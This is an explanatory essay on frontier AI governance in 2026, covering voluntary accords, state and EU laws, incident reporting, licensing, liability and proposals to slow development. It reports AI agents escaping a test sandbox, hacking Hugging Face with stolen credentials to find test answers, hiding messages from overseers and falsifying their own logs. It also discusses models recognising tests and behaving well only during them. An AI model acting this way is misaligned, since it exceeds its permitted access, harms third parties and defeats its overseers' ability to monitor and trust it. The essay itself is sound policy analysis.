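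Other arrangements give the evaluator less independence. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, it had access to the model for ten business days and otherwise relied mostly on information from Anthropic. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes terms closer to those of METR's longer project. Four organisations, including METR, publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

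### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Companies' safety frameworks differ, but a joint pledge could give all the leading developers the same minimum duties without waiting for a law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general.

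Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment. These controls should also stop models from breaking into other systems.
- A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
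- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord leaves open the possibility of future laws, but the companies committed to the measures regardless. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal duty. Neither Mascellino nor Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports any capability threshold, penalty for breaking the pledge, or point at which a company would have to stop.

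The main argument in its favour is speed. In the preceding months, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had got into other organisations' systems during tests, and passing a law in response would have taken longer. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", and he wants the whole industry to slow down.

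Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies still decide how much oversight they need and what it should cover. This weakens the protection that four layers of oversight would otherwise give. If each layer independently missed one serious problem in five, all four would miss only about one in 600. But if the auditor and the board see only what the internal team chooses to record, one omission at the start could hide a problem from every later layer.

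The board committee may be the most useful part, because a company's executives sometimes ignore problems. Basu cites a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that hears directly from the safety team could make such warnings harder to ignore, provided its members are independent enough to act on them.

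### A private rulebook for government review

A voluntary programme can also give a government early access to new models. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to create one. On 4 August the White House presented the programme to leading AI companies, which agreed to it. The administration does not plan to publish the terms.

Accounts from people close to the process conflict on whether 30 days is the maximum or the minimum time for testing a model before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that a developer can submit a model for up to 30 days before release. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026), the government expects at least 30 days. A maximum would limit the delay to the company, while a minimum would guarantee the government that much time for testing.

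According to Nolan, the review covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but officials have not clearly defined either condition. The government would keep submitted models in high-security environments and limit access by the developer's staff. This could help with a danger that release rules usually miss, which is that a company may use a powerful model internally for months before anyone outside knows about it.

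The review appears to exclude open-weight models, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most, even though nobody can recall a model's weights after publication. Some developers of open models also worry that the exclusion may lead customers to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. In that case, the review could strengthen the largest companies without making the excluded models any safer.

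Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed list of the government's tests of models' hacking skills might help attackers or let companies train their models to pass. It is much harder to justify hiding which models the review covers, how long it lasts and what happens when a model fails. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, called the arrangement a de facto licensing regime. Both can be right, because a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

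### Whether companies keep their promises

Companies have been making voluntary safety pledges since at least July 2023, when seven made commitments to the Biden White House. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*, the commitments were non-binding and applied only to future models more capable than those already available. More companies joined later.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used public disclosures to score how well 16 signatories had kept eight commitments. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The scores measure only publicly visible compliance, so a company might protect its weights better than its score suggests, but outsiders would have no reason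 to rely on a promise without disclosure.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, as saying the companies had also committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. Four more companies joined later, and by METR's count in 2025, twelve had published a safety policy. That is a fairly good result for a voluntary pledge, but publishing a policy is easier than keeping the rest of the pledge. Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments, and its current policy no longer contains an unconditional promise to hold back until it has reduced the risk.

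The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks independent experts to grade companies' safety practices. In its December 2025 index, the highest overall grade among eight companies was a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. The grades depend on what the experts consider adequate, so they do not show whether a company has broken its own promises.

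In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had breached its own safety commitments by finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. The longer interval may well have produced better tests, but the change also shows how a company can improve its compliance record by changing the rule.

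Keeping a promise lowers risk only if the company would otherwise have done less, and none of these studies can establish what a company would have done without its promise. Anthropic's jailbreak-testing goal is a modest example of how a promise might help. The company set a public deadline when it was only moderately confident of success, and finished early. But it might have done the same work without a deadline, since better jailbreak testing also helps it sell its models. Promises are much harder to keep when they would delay a profitable release.

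## What do binding laws add?

A law can bind companies that never made a voluntary commitment and penalize those that break one. It can also help officials get information that a company would rather keep private. A law lowers risk only if it changes how somebody behaves, and most AI laws are so new that it is easier to explain how they should work than to measure whether they do.

### The law in December 2026

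California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), the first state law of its kind, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought the New York act close to California's law. The amendments adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. One difference is that the amended act gives New York's financial regulator broad power to write further rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

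The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

| Law | Who has the main duties | Start date | Maximum penalty |
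|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with the same revenue threshold | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Duties: 2 August 2025. Fines: 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

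Developers whose models were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum EU fine is €300 million. A company that expects to earn $50 million by releasing a model a few weeks early has little financial reason to fear a single $1 million penalty, even if it is certain to pay it.

The American laws may not last because of federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

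Congress could override state laws but has not. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would have suspended state laws on developing AI, but not those on using it. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, lists independent audits, incident reports and a single national standard among the bill's provisions. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows the bill still in committee, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

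Pre-emption would not necessarily raise the risk. SB 53 requires no independent audits, so replacing it with a well-enforced FRONTIER Act could make the rules stricter. Pre-emption could raise the risk if the federal law went out of date while still blocking the states, because no state could pass its own law to fill the gap.

### Disclosure and whistleblower protection

SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must also publish the model's abilities, intended uses and risk assessment results, according to Brookings. Publication should let outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did, and the state attorney general can sue if the two differ.

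California's SB 53 makes a company's voluntary safety promises legally binding, but the company still writes them. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. It was the first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI denied the accusation. The company argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The law also lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

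SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. A large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. The summaries are due every three months by default, though a developer may set another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. They are confidential, so their value depends on whether the office employs anyone who can judge the quality of the assessments.

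Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out. The law forbids large developers from punishing employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger, and it requires an anonymous internal reporting channel. But even to report anonymously, an employee must know about the problem, recognise it as serious and trust the protection. Late amendments removed contractors from the protected group, according to a California Assembly analysis. This leaves a significant gap because contractors do much of the industry's testing.

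### Incident reporting

Reporting rules are based on the idea that small failures give warning of larger ones. A developer notices a problem and reports it to the government, which finds the cause and warns other developers so they can fix the same weakness. California's law failed at the first step in its first year, because the worst known incident did not meet the law's definition of an incident.

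In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models were in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no route to the open internet. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how they found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that fetched outside software, moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet, and used stolen credentials to break into the AI company Hugging Face in search of the test answers. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its test.

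SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Behaviour in a test designed to bring out such deception does not count.

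Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. One could perhaps argue that the hack fit the fourth category, because investigators from METR and Redwood Research reported later that month that the AI agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, and OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. But a law that depends on such an argument will not produce prompt reports. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts, and none of these incidents triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

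The gap was a legislative choice. The Assembly analysis lists an amendment that limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, defined incidents more broadly. It included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener believes it would have covered the hack, and the wording makes this plausible.

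Under a broader definition, OpenAI might have had to report the irregular activity it detected in May. That would have given the state about two months' warning, although nobody knows whether officials would have understood the report or acted on it. The law also requires very little detail. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use, but it doesn't have to give the cause.

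### What aviation has that AI lacks

Air travel is a well-known case of an industry that became safer by studying its failures. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that the worldwide risk of dying in a commercial air accident or attack fell about 39-fold, from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22.

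In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn TWA's. Six weeks later, in December, a TWA airliner on the same approach descended too early and hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board. This failure to share a near miss led the US government to set up a confidential reporting system for the whole industry in 1976. NASA runs it because pilots might not confess to the regulator, which can suspend their licences. The regulator also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days.

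The National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the regulator, investigates accidents. It cannot fine anyone or write rules, which makes it easier for the Board to criticise the regulator as well as the airline. From the late 1990s, US airlines, manufacturers and officials also pooled accident and incident data to choose which hazards to fix first. They estimate that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

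Reporting is only part of the reason flying became safer, since engines, radar and collision warnings also improved. And reports prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records of more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport in about three years.

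Frontier AI lacks several of the conditions that made this system work. Airlines can't hide a crash, but KQED points out that nobody knows how many developers have had a breakout and kept it quiet. Aircraft carry recorders that survive the accident and that pilots can't easily alter, whereas OpenAI's agents falsified their own logs. Crash investigators can demand evidence, but OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood to study only 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

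AI also changes faster than aircraft do. An airline may fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a lesson from one flight can make thousands of later ones safer, whereas a lesson about one AI model may be out of date within a year. And the worst AI accidents, unlike air crashes, may leave no one to investigate them.

Governments could create some of these conditions by law. They could require companies to report near misses to a body with no power to punish, and let independent investigators see everything. But these reporting rules would not slow AI development to the pace of aircraft design.

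### Testing, with the power to block

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also takes aviation as a model but focuses on aircraft certification. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he proposed that the United States require tests of every model above a certain amount of computing power. A qualified third party would check for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

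Amodei previously supported only transparency laws, including SB 53. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills have since made the risks clear enough to justify stricter laws. His argument that rules should follow evidence is reasonable, though it comes from the head of a company that can afford the tests more easily than a new rival could.

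Blocking the release of a model that fails a safety test changes a company's incentives more than a fine does, because a blocked model earns nothing. The results depend on how accurate the test is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones. The regulator blocks four dangerous models and about five safe ones. The share of released models that are dangerous falls from 5% to about 1%, but more than half of the blocked companies have a legitimate complaint. If models learn to recognise the test and behave well during it, so that it catches only 40% of the dangerous ones, three dangerous models are released and about five safe ones are still blocked.

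A check before release also comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, and at least one of them had not been released. Amodei's proposal partly addresses this by adding security standards and prompt reporting of incidents. The tests would also need to begin before a company uses a powerful model widely within its own systems.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

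Amodei's proposal applies to models above a computing threshold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such thresholds are aimed at the wrong target. Their main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024 that could outperform many frontier models at coding. Its training almost certainly took fewer than the 10²⁶ operations that SB 1047 would have used as a threshold. Models like it gain ability by "thinking" longer when in use, and a training threshold does not count that computation.

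Even measuring the computing power used in training is difficult. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed run halfway through. If an AI system invents a more efficient design, a model that uses the design may need far less computing power than the system that invented it. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a regulator could set a rule for each of these cases, but companies would exploit the rules and states might choose different ones.

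A law could instead apply to models with dangerous abilities, whatever their size. This would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as organisations. Their sample text covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They compare AI companies to banks, whose products change constantly and can become dangerous through a failure elsewhere in the firm. A drug, by contrast, does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. Rules for the whole company can cover risks that don't come from any single model, such as a stolen research secret, a malicious employee, or several weaker models working together.

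This approach better fits the Hugging Face incident, where much of the problem lay in how OpenAI built its sandbox and monitored its tests. It also exempts small companies. But it would miss a dangerous system that costs little to build, and it would miss thieves with a stolen model, who would not have to spend $1 billion. SB 53 combines the two approaches by setting thresholds for both the model and the company, but it measures the company by revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would escape the main duties. A spending threshold would cover that laboratory. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say they tie its coverage to spending on research and development.

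### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission to do the work. The regulator could require good security and safety staff before a company trains its next model, inspect the company and withdraw the licence if standards slip. Licensing covers training and internal use, which a check on release does not, and losing a licence would hurt a company far more than any fine in California.

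Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes, on principle, laws that require permission in advance. He defends "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try new technologies unless somebody can show serious harm. On this view, the regulator should bear the burden of proof, because nobody sees the benefits of products that never get permission. The argument is strong for most software but weaker for a system whose first serious failure could kill many people, because proof of harm may come only from that failure.

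A more practical objection is that officials often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, a point from the economist Friedrich Hayek that Amodei himself raises. If a single licensing office requires a safety method that turns out not to work, every licensed company will use it, and none may be free to try a better one. Central licensing therefore gives up some of the protection that comes from developers making different mistakes. It also creates a regulator that established companies could capture.

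Licensing works worst where people can easily carry on without a licence. Wiener, who wrote both California bills, points out that people can already download countless open models, many from abroad. A licence requirement is much easier to enforce on the few companies that spend billions on training than on everybody who modifies a model. Even the narrower requirement would need inspectors who can judge the work, and they are scarce.

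### Liability and insurance

Liability law makes whoever causes harm pay for it but leaves the choice of precautions to the company. A company therefore has a financial incentive to spend on safety as long as this costs less than the damages it avoids. Insurance can strengthen this incentive if insurers inspect companies and charge careless ones more.

The argument fails when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. If a company's total assets are *W*, and it has a probability *p* of causing harm *D*, then

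$$\text{expected harm} = p\,D \qquad \text{expected loss to the company} = p \times \min(D, W)$$

Suppose that *p* is 1%, *D* is $1 trillion and *W* is $100 billion. A safety measure that halves *p* saves society $5 billion on average but saves the company only $500 million. If the measure costs $1 billion, the company has no financial reason to pay for it.

Compulsory insurance helps only up to the amount insured. American nuclear operators must carry private insurance and, after a serious accident, pay into a shared fund. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about damage beyond that. AI catastrophes are also hard to price, because insurers rely on records of past losses and almost none exist. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers wanted permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

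The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts make companies pay in advance for possible catastrophes by awarding extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. A court might have done this for the attack on Hugging Face. But it would have had to estimate how likely the attack was to become a catastrophe, and two honest experts' estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand.

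Liability law works well for harms that are common, easy to trace and small enough for the responsible company to pay for. The EU is extending it to more such harms from AI. Its revised product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person therefore need not prove that the maker was careless. They still have to show that a defect caused their injury, though courts may presume this when the technical evidence is too complex. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

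### What has changed so far

There is little evidence yet that the new laws have made AI safer. California's first official summary of incident reports is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, so there are no official counts of incidents yet. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Large developers have published frameworks, but California's emergency office acknowledges that the major ones were already doing so voluntarily. Any effect of the laws on the major developers is probably greater in the confidential summaries, which nobody outside the government can check.

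Enforcement has barely begun. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating the OpenAI hack. The European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI for only four months, which is hardly enough time to finish a contested case.

Older laws offer a more encouraging example. Bonta opened an investigation into xAI in January 2026, after its chatbot produced sexualised images of real people. That month the company said it had added measures to refuse such requests, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. Other governments were also pressing xAI at the time, so the investigation may not have been what prompted the change. The June export controls on Fable 5 show that binding orders can work fast when an official is willing to use them.

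The hack changed OpenAI's position on regulation. Its leaders had opposed SB 1047, but in August the company called for SB 53 to require more than reporting, according to Fortune (2026). Public embarrassment may explain this change better than the law does, since OpenAI disclosed the incident even though SB 53 did not require it to.

### Where governments lack capacity

Passing a law is often easier than finding people who can carry it out. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information up to 31 August 2026 to assess whether 24 countries had "relatively stable arrangements" for each of 22 indicators. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and researchers at two Beijing institutions led the writing. The table matches some indicators to the legal tools that depend on them.

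| Capacity | Countries with stable arrangements | Tool that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 of 24 | All of them |
| Disclosure and records of safety commitments | 10 of 24 | Disclosure duties |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | 6 of 24 | Incident reporting |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Fewer than 40% | Mandatory testing |
| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | 5 of 24 | Power to block release |
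| Setting the boundaries of responsibility | About a quarter | Liability |

Countries are best prepared to write standards and worst prepared to control deployment. Only 7 of the 24 countries have stable arrangements for the resources and organisation their policies need, and only 7 can routinely exchange warnings and hold joint exercises with other countries. Limited cross-border coordination is a serious weakness because a model trained in one country can break into a company in another.

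The countries are not a random sample, and 13 of them are rich, so the world as a whole is probably less prepared. The study also relies on what governments publish, so a country may get no credit for testing models in secret, or get credit for announcing a reporting system that nobody uses. California has a reporting portal, deadlines and penalties, but it learned about the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

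## Would slowing or pausing development lower the risk?

Today's AI laws mostly require developers to test their models, disclose risks and report incidents. None of them limits how fast AI may improve. Proposals for such a limit differ in how far they go:

- With a *slower pace*, developers keep building more capable models but take longer over each step.
- With a *conditional pause*, they carry on until an agreed warning sign appears, then stop certain work until they have dealt with the problem.
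- With an *indefinite halt*, everyone stops building more capable AI and starts again only when there is good evidence that it would be safe.

Slowing or pausing development would give people more time to prepare. Safety researchers could use the time to work out why models misbehave, governments could pass laws and hire inspectors, and defenders could patch software or prepare for biological attacks. A delay does little good if nobody uses it well. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, its partners found software flaws much faster than anyone fixed them.

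Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous ability is two years away at the current pace and that researchers need five years to learn how to control it. Halving the pace gives them four years, which isn't enough. A conditional pause can give them all five, but only if someone notices the warning sign before the ability arrives. A halt doesn't depend on a warning, but people lose the benefits of better AI in the meantime. A halt may also slow the safety research if researchers need to study more capable models.

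### Amodei's call for a slower pace

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the race towards self-improving AI. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls on the industry to slow down.

Amodei's first reason was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

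The plan has three steps. Each company would first admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has since done. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with some help from governments. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the kinds of agreement Amodei has in mind, from easiest to hardest: a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; tests before release; and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

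Amodei does not want to stop training models. When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because models then could not deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling systems that could. Today's models can do both, and he thinks an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason to slow down now, though someone could use the same reasoning at any later date to argue that the models of that time are still too weak to justify a pause.

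Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably on the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators too, and OpenAI put off selling its shares to the public this year while it continued its safety work. By 15 September, OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety measures, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

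President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". Other critics agreed with Amodei about the danger but not about who should deal with it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that an unrestrained commercial race is likely to end badly, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The leading company has an interest in a slowdown that preserves its lead. That is a good reason for someone else to set the terms, though it doesn't make the slowdown a bad idea.

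OpenAI has since made at least one conditional pause. Fortune reported that in late September the company paused training for the second time, after its agents again escaped from a sandbox. A company can evidently stop quickly when it wants to, but it also decides for itself when to start again.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and Anthropic believes it can build AI safely. Amodei writes that the company would stop if that last belief changed. As of early December, no US law or international agreement limits the pace of AI development.

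### The United Nations, the United States and China

*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the week the UN General Assembly opened in New York, nine days after Amodei's September essay. On Monday, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. On Tuesday, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On Wednesday, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards.

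Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants countries to halt work on the most dangerous AI abilities, especially self-improvement. The institute also wants countries to bar developers that fail basic safety requirements from their markets, an unusually practical option for countries with no leading AI companies. A large market such as the EU could put real pressure on a developer this way without waiting for the US or China to agree.

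Any global limit would still need both the United States and China. By mid-September, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's coming meeting with Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit later that month, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline would not slow AI development in either country, but it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if an escaped AI system attacked a Chinese company and Beijing mistook the attack for an American operation.

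### Do safety talks need a legal waiver?

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the leaders' public statements formed an illegal agreement among competitors to slow development, and that slower development would make subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law.

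Amodei had anticipated the problem and suggested that the government issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Companies then asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the title indicates, the administration suspected them of trying to keep out competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both stricter rules and an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

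Antitrust law may already discourage useful cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint testing and information sharing even when they are clearly beneficial. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis of a 2025 joint safety evaluation in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models they had already released. Antitrust worries may be one reason that companies don't test each other's unreleased models, where the results would matter most. The harm from deterred cooperation is hard to measure because the projects never happen.

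On the other side, the lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than one would expect from the debate over an antitrust waiver. Most antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

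The legal risk depends largely on what the companies want to agree. Sharing a method for detecting deceptive models is fairly easy to defend. Agreeing to delay products is much riskier because it limits what customers can buy, and good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

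Guidance from regulators is also limited because it can reassure companies that the government won't sue them but can't stop customers from suing, as they did in the September case. The customers may well lose, since a court would first have to accept that publicly endorsing an essay amounts to an agreement. Even so, the companies would face less legal risk if Congress set the pace by law, because they wouldn't need to agree on it among themselves.

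### An Off Switch and a Halt

A more drastic proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that considers human extinction the likely result of building superintelligence soon. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls for a Halt, a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI until researchers can justify confidence in continuing, which could take decades.

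They acknowledge that governments are not ready to agree to this. For now, they ask for an Off Switch, the technology, laws and institutions that would let countries stop dangerous AI projects everywhere if they decided to. Countries could build one without committing to use it. A government that worries about terrorists but not about misaligned AI could still want it, because the same monitoring would help with both. The Off Switch would need to handle emergencies, such as an escaped AI system, and sustain a pause for years.

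Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three alternatives and rate each on four dangers. "Lock-in" means that harmful values or a bad regime become permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

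Light-Touch is roughly the present arrangement, in which private companies develop AI with little government involvement. Barnett and Scher reject it because companies race one another and can't protect their models from theft by foreign governments, and because capable models would also spread to terrorists. They doubt that defences can keep up with threats such as biological weapons, which are easier to use than to stop, even with the heavy investment in defensive technology that some people favour. They also expect governments to step in once AI affects national security, so they don't think the arrangement can last.

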